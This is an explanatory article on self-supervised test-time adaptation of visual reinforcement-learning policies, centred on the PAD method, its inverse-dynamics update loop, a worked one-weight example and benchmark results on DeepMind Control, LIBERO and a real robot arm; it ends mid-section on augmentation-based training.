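# Self-supervised test-time adaptation of visual reinforcement-learning policies

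## Why a trained visual policy fails when the scene changes

A visual policy is a neural network that maps camera images to actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. Engineers usually train it in one scene, often a simulated one, then run it in a place that looks different because of new lighting, a patterned tablecloth or a shifted camera. Its performance often collapses, even though the task and the physics are the same. Self-supervised test-time adaptation methods keep training part of the policy while it runs. The new scene provides no rewards or correct answers, so these methods train on a prediction task whose answers come with the data. For example, a robot's control program records each command it sends, so a network can learn to infer that command from the images before and after it.

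### Encoder and control head

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy network's weights to maximize the episodic return, which is the sum of rewards over one run of the task, called an episode. When the observations are images, the network has to learn from this same reward both what to extract from the pixels and how to act on it.

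It helps to treat the network as two parts. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, and Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, split it in the same way:

z = encoder(o), a = head(z)

The encoder turns the observation o into features z, and the control head turns z into the action a. In Hansen and Wang's main experiments, o is a stack of three consecutive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, since a single frame carries little information about speed. Eleven convolutional layers reduce the stack to 14,112 numbers, which the head uses to compute a mean and a variance for the action.

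This training doesn't require any component of z to have a meaning of its own, such as the angle of a knee. The reward trains the encoder and head together, and the head learns to handle only the kind of z that the encoder produces from training images.

### A walker in front of a video

The walker is a simulated two-legged figure from the benchmark introduced in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). Its walking task rewards an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000.

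Hansen and colleagues trained walkers with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured a mean return of 847 in the training scene. The same policies scored 414 with randomized colours and 616 with a natural video playing behind the figure, although the body, joints and reward had not changed. Hansen and Wang ran a harder test in which the video replaced the entire background instead of only the sky. A similar policy scored 606 with the video in the sky but 56 in the harder test. Hansen and colleagues also trained a blind walker, whose only input was its own previous actions, and it scored 235. The two papers use slightly different networks, but the gap between 56 and 235 is wide enough to suggest that a policy can perform worse with unfamiliar images than with no images.

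*Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes such a visual shift. A noise function f turns each clean image o into a cluttered image f(o), while the hidden state of the world, its dynamics and the reward stay the same. The paper also assumes that f is injective, meaning that two different clean images never become the same cluttered one, so the cluttered image still contains everything the policy needs. But encoder(f(o)) differs from encoder(o), and the head was never trained on such features. It still outputs an action, and a few bad actions can tip the walker into postures that were rare in training. The policy then faces an unfamiliar pose as well as an unfamiliar background.

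Injectivity is a strong assumption for a real camera. Thick fog or a hand over the lens destroys information, and no update to the encoder can recover it from that image.

Training in a single fixed scene makes the encoder needlessly fragile. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, point out that every change in the original simulator's images reflects a change in a task-relevant variable. The encoder therefore isn't trained to ignore irrelevant changes. Hansen and Wang found that their baseline policies tended to rely on features such as shadows, which can correlate with the reward during training but be missing later. Researchers call this observational overfitting.

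Small changes to a scene can make a trained visual policy fail. Stone and colleagues trained policies on clean scenes and then faded a video into the background. The best policies lost half their score before the video made up 10% of the blend. Colour changes were much less harmful, causing the same loss at 0.6 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Camera changes fell in between, at 0.2. The policies seemed to do equally badly whether the distraction moved or stood still, so background motion cannot be the main cause.

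### What is available after deployment

Continuing reinforcement learning in the new scene could adapt the policy, but it requires a reward. A simulator can compute the exact distance between a cube and its target, whereas on a real table someone has to measure it. *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment* (Hansen and Wang, 2021) notes that rewards in real use often require human feedback or careful engineering, neither of which scales.

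The methods in this field work without a reward signal. They also have no labels, such as the correct action or a clean version of the camera image, and no signal that the scene has changed. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this condition to current robot policies. The disturbance may begin in the middle of a task, and the method is given neither its type nor its starting time. The method may, however, use a small set of recordings made beforehand under normal conditions. Researchers still compute returns or success rates in the new scene, but only to evaluate the methods.

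Only the stream of images and the record of actions remain to train on, and they make a poor training set by ordinary standards. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand independent photographs. The policy's actions also determine which images come next. If a walker falls over, for example, the new images show it on the ground. An update that makes the policy worse will therefore also change the data for the next update.

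### Preparing beforehand or adapting afterwards

One answer is to train for robustness before deployment, which domain randomization does by varying the simulator. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table. For every training image, they randomized the textures of the table, floor, background and robot, as well as the lights, the camera, the image noise and the number of irrelevant objects. The textures were flat colours, gradients and checker patterns. They wanted enough variety that a real photograph would fall within the range of the training images, and did not aim for realism.

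Image augmentation gets a similar effect by editing the pictures after the simulator has drawn them. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, tested crops, colour jitter, cut-out patches and random convolution, which passes the image through a filter layer with random weights. Hansen and Wang added random overlay, which blends the observation with an unrelated photograph ε:

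o′ = (1 − α)o + αε

They set α to 0.5 and drew the photographs from a collection of 1.8 million scenes.

Randomising colours and strongly augmenting images both make training harder. Hansen and colleagues trained walkers on 100 random colour schemes, which raised the score under new colours from 414 to 594 but lowered the score in the original scene from 847 to 756. They had to draw the training colours from a narrower range than the test colours because training on the full range did not converge. Strong augmentation can also lower scores in changed scenes. In Hansen and Wang's tests with a video in the sky, a walker that learned directly from randomly convolved images scored 169, compared with 606 for the policy trained with plain cropping. Their method, SODA, avoids much of this difficulty by using only clean images for reinforcement learning and separately training the encoder to give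 an augmented image the same features as its original.

Domain randomization in its basic form also requires someone to guess in advance what will change. Augmentation does not always need an accurate guess, since policies trained by SODA with photographic overlays also did well under random colours, which look nothing like the overlays.

The alternative is to adapt the policy after the scene changes. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea as test-time training for image classification, and it was later applied to visual control. The network has a shared feature extractor that leads to two branches. One classifies the object in the image, and the other predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network learns both tasks together during training. A test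 image has no label, but the program can rotate it by a known angle, compute the rotation branch's error, and adjust the shared extractor to reduce that error. The object branch makes its prediction after this adjustment.

Sun and colleagues tried a standard version, which takes ten gradient steps on altered copies of a single image and discards the updates before the next image, and an online version, which takes one step per image and keeps the updates. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and compression, the online version more than tripled accuracy on many of the most severe corruptions and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 0.1%. Accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images.

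The choice of auxiliary task mattered even there. Test-time training brought no gain on video frames of airplanes. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an airplane against an empty sky often has no recognizable upright orientation. Sun and colleagues linked the benefit to agreement between the gradients of the main and auxiliary tasks.

Test-time adaptation is harder for a policy than for a classifier. Sun and colleagues shuffled their test images before the online runs, and a classifier's prediction for one image does not affect the next image. A robot receives its observations in sequence, and its actions affect what it sees next. Hansen and colleagues nevertheless applied the idea to control in the same year with Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), which updates the encoder at each step and keeps the policy head fixed.

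### The test beds and their scores

Most of the early evidence comes from variants of the DeepMind Control Suite. *dm_control* (2020) states that a perfect return of 1,000 is not usually achievable and that a return below 800 is certainly suboptimal. The 800 threshold is of limited use for policies that work from images. Hansen and colleagues' SAC policy reached only 387 on the running cheetah task without any visual shift, because full reward there requires a speed of 10 metres per second. The best comparison for a policy's score under shift is its score in the training scene.

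Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB) trains policies in one fixed scene and tests them in four kinds of altered scene. Two randomize the colours of the background, the floor and the figure, at an easy and a hard level. The other two use video, which replaces the sky at the easy level and the whole background at the hard level. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an extension, DMC-GB2, that adds geometric changes such as rotated and shifted images.

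The Distracting Control Suite combines colour changes, video backgrounds and camera movement on six tasks. Its standard benchmark lets policies train with the distractions, so the scores do not measure transfer from a clean scene, but they are still low. One of the better algorithms averaged 820 without distractions, 343 at the easy level with moving distractions and 103 at the medium level. Stone and colleagues also found that combining distractions lowered scores more than multiplying their separate effects would predict.

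CRLMaze is a three-dimensional maze built in the engine of the video game Doom to study learning under changing lights, textures and objects (Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues, 2019, *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*). The agent can turn left, turn right or go forward. It gains 100 points for each column it collects and loses 200 for each lantern it touches, so negative totals are common. In Hansen and colleagues' version, a random agent scored about −870. A trained agent scored 371 in the maze it was trained in and −380 after the wall textures changed. The second score had a standard error of 145, so small differences on CRLMaze mean little.

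Work on robot arms mostly uses LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks for a Franka Panda arm. Studies report the success rate, the percentage of attempts that complete the task. *LIBERO* (2023) groups the tasks into suites that vary spatial layout, objects or goals, plus a suite of 100 mixed tasks. Current studies generally use ten tasks of each type, and the ten long, multi-stage tasks are called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations (*RoMAN-Flow*, 2026), and many policies learn by imitating these instead of from rewards. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

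*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added seven kinds of disturbance, and its full set has 10,030 task variants. Of these, *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,076 with new background textures, 1,142 with new lighting and 1,599 with a changed camera. The success rates below, in percent, come from *LIBERO-Plus*.

| Policy | Unchanged | Background | Lighting | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
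| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 16.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 15.8 |

A wrist camera accounts for much of the difference, because its close view of the gripper changes little when the room changes. Newer policies have narrowed the gap more for backgrounds than for viewpoints. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 94.1% under changed backgrounds and 86.8% under changed lighting, but 60.9% under camera changes, where the best competing policy reached about 76%.

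Degraded images also remain a problem. When Lee and colleagues tested frozen policies on LIBERO-10 tasks with severe blur and fog, average success fell from 71.5% to 43.9% for the vision-language-action model SmolVLA, and from 81.5% to 58.7% for GR00T N1.7.

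## How policy adaptation during deployment works

PAD trains a policy network with two outputs, one that chooses actions and one that solves a self-supervised auxiliary task. After deployment, Hansen and colleagues keep training the network on the auxiliary task alone. Both outputs depend on the same encoder, so an update that improves the auxiliary predictions in the new scene also changes the features used to choose actions. PAD relies on this change to improve the actions.

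### One encoder and two heads

For the DeepMind Control tasks, Hansen and colleagues used an encoder of eight convolutional layers followed by two heads of identical design. Each head has three more convolutional layers and then a few fully connected ones. The control head outputs an action and the auxiliary head outputs a prediction. An image therefore passes through eleven convolutional layers before the network outputs an action, as in Hansen and Wang's network, but PAD changes only the first eight after deployment. The other three belong to the control head and keep their trained weights.

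The usual auxiliary task is inverse dynamics, which means predicting the action taken between two consecutive observations. The program encodes both observations and passes both sets of features to the auxiliary head:

z_t = encoder(o_t), z_{t+1} = encoder(o_{t+1})

â_t = inverse(z_t, z_{t+1})

It then compares the prediction â_t with the recorded action a_t. If actions are continuous, like the forces at the walker's joints, the loss is the mean squared error:

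L = mean of (â_t − a_t)²

The mean runs over the components of the action and the examples in the batch. If actions are discrete, as in CRLMaze with its three moves, the auxiliary head outputs a probability for each action. The loss is then the cross-entropy, −log p(a_t), where p(a_t) is the probability the head gave to the action the agent took. If the head gives each of the three moves a probability of one third, the loss is 1.10. If it gives the correct move a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

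PAD can also use the rotation task that Sun and colleagues used for image classification. This task needs only one observation at a time, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

During training, the network minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

J(encoder, control head) + α · L(encoder, auxiliary head)

J is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and the constant α weights the auxiliary task. Each loss updates its own head and the encoder. The examples come from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions from many moments of many episodes.

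*A Geometric Perspective on Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation* (Bodnar, Hausman and colleagues, 2020) describes the same arrangement in more detail for Soft Actor-Critic, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate how much reward will follow them. Both share the encoder with the inverse dynamics network. After deployment, the auxiliary gradient updates the inverse dynamics network and the encoder but not the actor or critic. Bodnar and colleagues also applied the scheme to QT-Opt, which has no actor and picks the action its critic scores highest. PAD therefore needs a shared encoder but no particular reinforcement-learning algorithm.

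### Why the joint training has to come first

PAD cannot be added at deployment to a policy trained in the ordinary way, because the auxiliary head must already predict well in the training scene. An untrained head would make large errors in any scene, and its gradients would carry little information about what had changed.

The two tasks also need to depend on the encoder in compatible ways. Hansen and colleagues assume that the gradients of the self-supervised task correlate sufficiently with those of the reinforcement-learning task. Joint training makes this more plausible because both heads learn from the same features, but the auxiliary head could still rely mostly on features that the control head hardly uses.

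Joint training with the auxiliary task may change the policy even without updates during deployment, so the fair baseline for PAD is the same jointly trained policy with the updates switched off. On the walker with randomized colours, that baseline scored 406, about the same as plain SAC's 414. In this case the auxiliary task did not make the policy more robust by itself, so any gain from PAD must come from the updates.

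### The loop during deployment

Each episode starts with the weights from training. The first action comes from the unadapted policy, because the program has no transition to learn from yet. From then on, it repeats these steps:

1. Receive the new observation o_t that follows the previous action a_{t−1}.
2. Combine them with the previous observation into a transition (o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t).
3. Compute the auxiliary loss L on that transition and take one gradient step on the encoder and the auxiliary head.
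4. Pass o_t through the updated encoder and the unchanged control head to get the next action a_t.
5. Carry out a_t.

If θ_e stands for the encoder's weights, θ_s for the auxiliary head's weights and η for the learning rate, the update in step 3 is:

θ_e ← θ_e − η · ∂L/∂θ_e

θ_s ← θ_s − η · ∂L/∂θ_s

The recorded action is a fixed label in this calculation, so no gradient flows through it to the encoder, even though the encoder's output was used to choose that action.

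The changes accumulate until the episode ends. A walker episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps and each action repeats for four steps, so the policy makes 250 decisions. PAD takes one gradient step per decision, which gives it roughly 250 updates to correct the encoder. On the cartpole tasks, where a cart has to balance a pole, each action repeats for eight steps, so PAD gets only about 125 updates.

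PAD does not test whether the scene has changed. It runs the same loop in the training scene, where the auxiliary loss is low but rarely exactly zero, so the encoder keeps changing there too. Hansen and colleagues found that these updates generally did not lower performance in the training scene.

The loss can also rise when the images look normal but the physics has changed. If a tablecloth adds friction, a command that used to slide an object ten centimetres may slide it only six. An inverse dynamics model trained on the bare table would then infer a weaker command than the robot gave. The resulting gradient adjusts the encoder, even though the error comes from friction rather than from how the scene looks. Hansen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because inverse dynamics connects observations directly to actions and may let the policy compensate for changes in both appearance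 and physics.

### Making a batch from one transition

A single transition contains two observations and one action. Hansen and colleagues turn it into a batch of 32 examples by random cropping. The program copies both observations 32 times and crops each copy at a random position. The frames measure 100 by 100 pixels and the crops 84 by 84, so a crop's position can vary by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically.

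The program crops all three frames in an observation with the same window, which preserves the small movements between them. But it uses different windows for the earlier and later observations in a pair, so the whole picture seems to jump between them by an amount unrelated to the action. This should make the auxiliary head rely less on the figure's position in the picture and more on changes within the figure, such as in the angle between a leg and the torso. When the policy acts, the program always uses the centre crop.

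All 32 examples are labeled with the same action and show the same pose against the same background. PAD also uses each transition for only one update and then discards it.

This lets adaptation begin after the first action and follow a background that keeps changing. But no term in the loss keeps the encoder close to what worked earlier in the episode. Bodnar and colleagues tried a less extreme version with a replay buffer. They first used the trained policy to collect 3,200 transitions in the new scene. Each update then used eight crops of each of 64 stored states, for a batch of 512. The replay version did better than updates on the latest transition alone over 50,000 transitions of adaptation, far longer than the single episodes in most of the original tests.

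Hansen and colleagues used different learning rates for different tasks. On DeepMind Control, they trained with a rate of 0.001, or 0.0003 for the cheetah task. Their paper lists no separate deployment rate for DeepMind Control, which suggests that they kept the same values. On CRLMaze, they used 0.0001 in training and 0.00001 during deployment.

The size of a step also depends on the optimizer. Wu, Chen and colleagues reran PAD as a baseline in *Multi-task Self-Supervised Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* and list Adam as the optimizer for their experiments. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a small auxiliary loss does not necessarily mean a small change to the encoder.

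### A worked example with one weight

This invented example has only one adjustable weight, so readers can follow the updates by hand.

An object sits at position x, and the policy should move it to 0. The policy receives a single brightness reading, o = kx, instead of a camera image, where k is the strength of the lighting. The encoder multiplies the reading by its only weight, w, to produce the feature z = wo. The control head outputs the action a = −z, which moves the object to x + a. The inverse model predicts that the action equals the change in the feature, z′ − z, where z′ is the feature after the move. The control head and the inverse model stay fixed, and only w can change.

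In training, k = 1 and w = 1, so the feature z equals the position x. The action is therefore −x, which moves the object to 0 in one move. The feature changes from x to 0, so the inverse model correctly predicts −x.

Now the lighting drops to half its strength, so k = 0.5. From x = 2, the first step goes as follows:

- The brightness is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the feature is 1 and the action is −1. The object stops at x = 1, halfway to its target.
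- The new brightness is 0.5 and the new feature is 0.5. The inverse model predicts 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, although the recorded action was −1.
- The loss is (−0.5 − (−1))² = 0.25.

To find the gradient, write the loss as a function of w, with o′ for the new brightness:

L = (w(o′ − o) − a)²

∂L/∂w = 2(w(o′ − o) − a)(o′ − o) = 2 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.5

A step of size 0.5 changes w from 1 to 1 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 1.25. The encoder now amplifies the dim reading slightly, so the next action will be stronger.

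Suppose that somebody puts the object back at x = 2 before every move, and that the updates accumulate. The results are then:

| Move | w | Action | Final position | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 1.54 | −1.54 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 1.81 | −1.81 | 0.19 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 1.97 | −1.97 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

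At w = 2, the feature is 2 × 0.5x = x, as in training, and the unchanged control head works again. None of the updates used the target position or the remaining distance. Adaptation succeeds because a feature at half its proper size causes both the wrong prediction and the weak action, so correcting the feature to fix the prediction also fixes the action.

If the object is not put back and instead continues from where it stopped, it gets close to 0 within a few moves and the actions become tiny. Because the gradient is proportional to the square of the action, learning almost stops and w settles a little above 1.33. The object still reaches its target, but the encoder remains wrong, and a new object at x = 2 would again stop short. What an encoder can learn during deployment therefore depends on the actions the policy takes.

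### Two changes to the update rule

Hansen and colleagues tested whether PAD benefits from accumulating its updates. In the alternative version, the program takes a gradient step on the latest transition, chooses an action with the adapted encoder and then restores the weights from training. In a separate experiment, they kept the accumulation but froze the auxiliary head, so that only the encoder changed. The scores for the walker with randomized colours were:

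| Version | Episodic return |
|---|---|
| No updates | 406 |
| Updates discarded after each step | 441 |
| Updates kept, auxiliary head frozen | 452 |
| Updates kept, both parts adapted (standard PAD) | 468 |

Discarding the updates lost 27 of the 62 points that standard PAD gained. A single step on the current transition helped, and carrying the changes forward produced the rest of the gain. However, discarding the updates worked better on Reacher, where an arm has to reach a target, and on Finger turn_easy, where a finger has to rotate an object to a target angle. One possible reason is that the target appears in the image but gives no information about which action the agent has just taken. Many accumulated updates could then weaken the features that locate the target, and restoring the weights would prevent this.

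Freezing the auxiliary head lowered performance by 16 points, which Hansen and colleagues considered negligible. They chose to adapt both the encoder and the head because the gradient must pass through the head anyway to reach the encoder, so updating the head adds very little computation. One reason to freeze the head is that it may otherwise reduce the loss by itself while the encoder stays wrong. In the brightness example, an inverse model that learned to double its output would predict every action perfectly, but the object would still stop halfway.

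Neither difference is large compared with the variation between training runs. The standard deviation over ten runs was 29 without updates and 47 with PAD. The uncertainty in the differences is probably smaller than this, because each version adapts the same trained policies and some of the variation should cancel out in a direct comparison. Even so, differences of 27 and 16 points on one task are too close to establish that accumulation matters much more than adapting the auxiliary head.

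### The computing cost of each action

A frozen policy processes one observation and outputs an action. Before each action, PAD encodes 64 crops, 32 from each of two observations, runs a backward pass to compute gradients, and encodes the current observation again with the new weights. It can't reuse features from the previous step because the encoder that produced them has changed. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. At that ratio, the encoder does nearly 200 times as much arithmetic per action as it would without adaptation. The increase in time is smaller because processors handle many of the crops in parallel.

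Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured the delay on real hardware by comparing PAD with SECANT, their method for training a robust policy beforehand, which runs without any updates. Averaged over 1,000 steps, SECANT was 65 times faster than PAD on a server processor and 42 times faster on a graphics card. The gradient step accounts for only part of this gap, because the two networks also differ in size. SECANT's encoder has four convolutional layers, while the one they used for PAD has six in the driving simulator and eleven on DeepMind Control. Timing the same network with and without updates would give a fairer estimate of the delay that adaptation adds.

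The delay matters more when the robot needs new commands more often. Fan and colleagues' simulated robot arms receive 20 commands per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for the update and the action together. They consider PAD impractical for mobile robots, which often carry small computers. However, Hansen and colleagues ran PAD on a physical robot arm, so the extra computation does not rule out use on real robots.

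Adaptation also uses more memory. A frozen network can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but adaptation has to store these outputs for all the crops because the gradient calculation uses them again. Wu and colleagues criticize PAD for using more memory, slowing inference and taking time to have an effect, so their own method uses auxiliary tasks only during training.

The robot could avoid some of the delay by acting immediately with the encoder from the previous step and running the update while it moves. Each action would then use an encoder that is one update out of date, which should matter little when a single update changes the weights only slightly.

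## What adaptation gained in tests, and how training for robustness compares

PAD usually raises a policy's score when the scene changes, but most of the gains are small. In its first tests, it recovered about a sixth of the return that policies lost under new colours. Later researchers tried harder visual changes and mostly measured smaller gains, and sometimes losses. Policies trained beforehand on heavily altered images have generally scored higher than PAD, although few of the comparisons were on equal terms.

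### Nine simulated tasks

Hansen and colleagues trained policies for nine DeepMind Control tasks in the original scenes and then changed how the scenes looked. The set includes walker, cartpole, cheetah, Reacher and finger-turning tasks, as well as "ball in cup", where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, and "finger spin", where a finger has to spin an object.

The researchers tested three kinds of change. In the colour test, they recoloured the background, the foreground and the figure according to 100 fixed colour schemes. In the video test, a natural video played behind the figure. In the object test, they added coloured shapes that the figure could see but not touch. They left out combinations that made no sense, such as a video background for a task without a visible background. For each task, they trained ten policies from different random seeds and started each policy from 100 random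 positions.

The table gives the average return of the jointly trained policy with its updates switched off and on.

| Task | Colours, off | Colours, on | Video, off | Video, on | Objects, off | Objects, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 406 | 468 | 694 | 717 | – | – |
| Walker, stand | 743 | 797 | 902 | 935 | – | – |
| Cartpole, swing up | 585 | 630 | 487 | 521 | 776 | 771 |
| Cartpole, balance | 835 | 848 | 691 | 687 | 964 | 960 |
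| Ball in cup | 471 | 563 | 362 | 436 | 482 | 545 |
| Finger, spin | 757 | 803 | 605 | 691 | 836 | 867 |
| Finger, turn | 283 | 304 | 355 | 362 | 326 | 347 |
| Cheetah, run | 121 | 159 | 164 | 206 | – | – |
| Reacher | 201 | 214 | – | – | – | – |

PAD raised the average in 19 of these 22 cases. The three losses were all on cartpole tasks, and none was larger than five points.

### How much of the lost return came back

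The gains look modest compared with how much the visual changes lowered scores. The next table shows scores averaged over the tasks in each test. Its last column gives the jointly trained policy's score in the original scene, without updates.

| Change | Plain SAC | Domain randomization | Joint training, no updates | PAD | Original scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours (9 tasks) | 467 | 464 | 489 | 532 | 755 |
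| Video (8 tasks) | 497 | 470 | 533 | 569 | 800 |
| Objects (5 tasks) | 583 | 561 | 677 | 698 | 828 |

New colours lowered the jointly trained policy's average score by 266 points, and PAD recovered 43 of them, about a sixth. With videos and distracting objects, PAD recovered about a seventh of the loss.

Many of the gains are also small compared with the differences between training runs. In six of the nine colour tasks, the gain was no larger than the standard deviation over the ten policies. For example, PAD added 46 points on finger spin, where the standard deviations were 62 without updates and 72 with them. But a standard deviation describes how much single policies differ, and the average of ten policies is about three times more precise. PAD also gained in all nine colour tasks. If the updates had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 512, the same as nine heads in a row from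 a fair coin. PAD therefore very probably helps under new colours, though its benefit on any one task is uncertain.

PAD's gain looks larger when measured against plain SAC than against the jointly trained policy. On ball in cup with distracting objects, Hansen and colleagues report an improvement of 208% over SAC, from 177 to 545. Joint training alone raised the score to 482, so the updates during deployment contributed only 63 of the 368 points gained.

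Domain randomization was a weak competitor in these tests. It scored slightly lower on average than plain SAC under new colours, even though its training colours overlapped with the test colours. It did even worse with videos, probably because random colours do not look much like natural footage. Beating this version of domain randomization does not show that adaptation is better than training for robustness in general.

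### Fine-tuning with rewards

Hansen and colleagues also compared PAD with fine-tuning that uses rewards from the new scene. They ran the unadapted policy in the recoloured scenes for 1, 10 or 100 episodes and recorded what happened, including the rewards. They then continued reinforcement learning on these recordings, updating both the encoder and the control head.

| Task | No updates | PAD | 1 rewarded episode | 10 rewarded episodes | 100 rewarded episodes |
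|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 406 | 468 | 395 | 489 | 561 |
| Walker, stand | 743 | 797 | 661 | 728 | 784 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 585 | 630 | 538 | 605 | 650 |

Fine-tuning on a single rewarded episode made all three policies worse. With ten episodes, fine-tuning beat PAD only at walking. With 100, it also beat PAD on the cartpole task but still did slightly worse at standing. PAD had no rewards and no recordings from before the test episode, so it made good use of very little data.

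The comparison is weaker evidence of how much a reward signal could achieve. The fine-tuned policies learned from a fixed set of recordings made by a policy that was already performing badly. The set included no data from the original scene. Even with 100 episodes, they recovered only about a quarter of the lost return. A policy that kept collecting new data as it improved might have done much better.

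### A real robot arm

PAD's gains were larger on a physical robot. Hansen and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Kinova Gen3 arm, which had to move its gripper to a red disc or push a yellow cube onto the disc. The policy received single frames from an uncalibrated camera and could move the gripper only horizontally. They tested the robot on a table resembling the simulated one, on a patterned tablecloth that also greatly increased friction, and under moving disco lights.

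Each success rate below comes from 25 runs, divided among five goal positions.

| Real task | Plain SAC | Domain randomization | Joint training, no updates | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, plain table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, tablecloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Push, plain table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Push, tablecloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
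| Push, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

Across all six settings, the updates reduced failures from 32 to 14 in 150 runs. The results for individual settings are less certain because each had only 25 runs. Pushing on the tablecloth improved from 16 successes to 22, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in ten comparisons. Under disco lights, the difference was only three successes.

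The larger gain may be partly due to how the robot tasks are scored. A push that stops just short of the disc counts as a complete failure, so a small improvement in accuracy can turn it into a success. Walker returns add up partial rewards at every step, so they change more gradually.

The tablecloth test also mixes a visual change with a physical one. To study physical changes more directly, Hansen and colleagues varied the pushing task in simulation, with 50 configurations for each kind of change.

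| Simulated change | Plain SAC | Domain randomization | Joint training, no updates | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's mass, size and friction | 66% | 64% | 72% | 82% |
| Position of the arm's mount | 68% | 58% | 86% | 84% |
| Speed of the gripper | 70% | 68% | 70% | 78% |
| All of these together | 56% | 50% | 48% | 76% |

With all the changes together, joint training without updates succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts and PAD in 38. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred comparisons. PAD's gain over plain SAC was 20 percentage points rather than 28, because joint training without updates did worse than SAC in this setting.

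These results support the idea that inverse dynamics can help a policy adapt to changed physics. But they don't fully separate the effects of physics from those of appearance, because a larger object or a differently mounted arm also changes the camera image.

### Retests with harder visual changes

Other researchers have since used PAD as a baseline for their own methods. In *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2022) used the Distracting Control Suite at its full intensity of 1.0, where scenes differ from the training scene much more than in most of the original tests. They modified the benchmark to apply only one kind of distraction at a time, and to keep that distraction the same from one episode to the next so that methods had time to adapt.

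Averaged over nine tasks, the policies scored 835 in clean scenes. The changed scenes gave these returns:

| Change | No adaptation | PAD | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 213 | 279 | 11% |
| Colours | 230 | 271 | 7% |
| Camera position | 319 | 326 | 1% |

PAD helped least with the camera, where a gain of seven points is too small to mean much. The standard deviations are all around 250 to 300, but they mostly reflect differences between the nine tasks, so they give little information about how reliable the average gains are. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that PAD struggles because its inverse dynamics loss does not push the new features towards those from training.

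In *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Yu trained a simulated Sawyer arm to open and close a drawer on a surface with a grid pattern, then tested it with the grid replaced by plain black or by photographs of materials. They measured the success rate over 100 attempts and averaged it over ten training runs.

| Surface | Opening, SAC | Opening, PAD | Closing, SAC | Closing, PAD |
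|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (training) | 98% | 84% | 100% | 95% |
| Black | 95% | 95% | 75% | 64% |
| Blanket | 28% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Fabric | 2% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Metal | 35% | 81% | 0% | 2% |
| Marble | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wood | 18% | 39% | 0% | 12% |

PAD more than doubled the success rate for opening the drawer on metal and wood, but did not change it on marble. Averaged over all seven surfaces, the success rate rose from 40% to 54% for opening and stayed at 25% for closing. Closing is visually harder because the gripper hides the drawer's handle, so the policy has to infer where the handle is.

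Wang and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because an unfamiliar texture requires large changes to the encoder, which may then produce features that the frozen control head was not trained on. The table cannot confirm this, because it compares PAD with plain SAC rather than with PAD's own policy with the updates switched off. Joint training may therefore account for some of the differences, including the lower scores on the training grid.

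### Training on altered images

Training for robustness became a stronger alternative to adaptation after the first PAD tests. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021), by Hansen, Su and Wang, introduced SVEA, a way to use strongly augmented images without destabilizing reinforcement learning.

The instability arises because the critic partly learns from its own estimates of future reward. In simplified form, its target is the reward just received plus its estimate for the next step:

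y = r + γ · Q(o′, a′)

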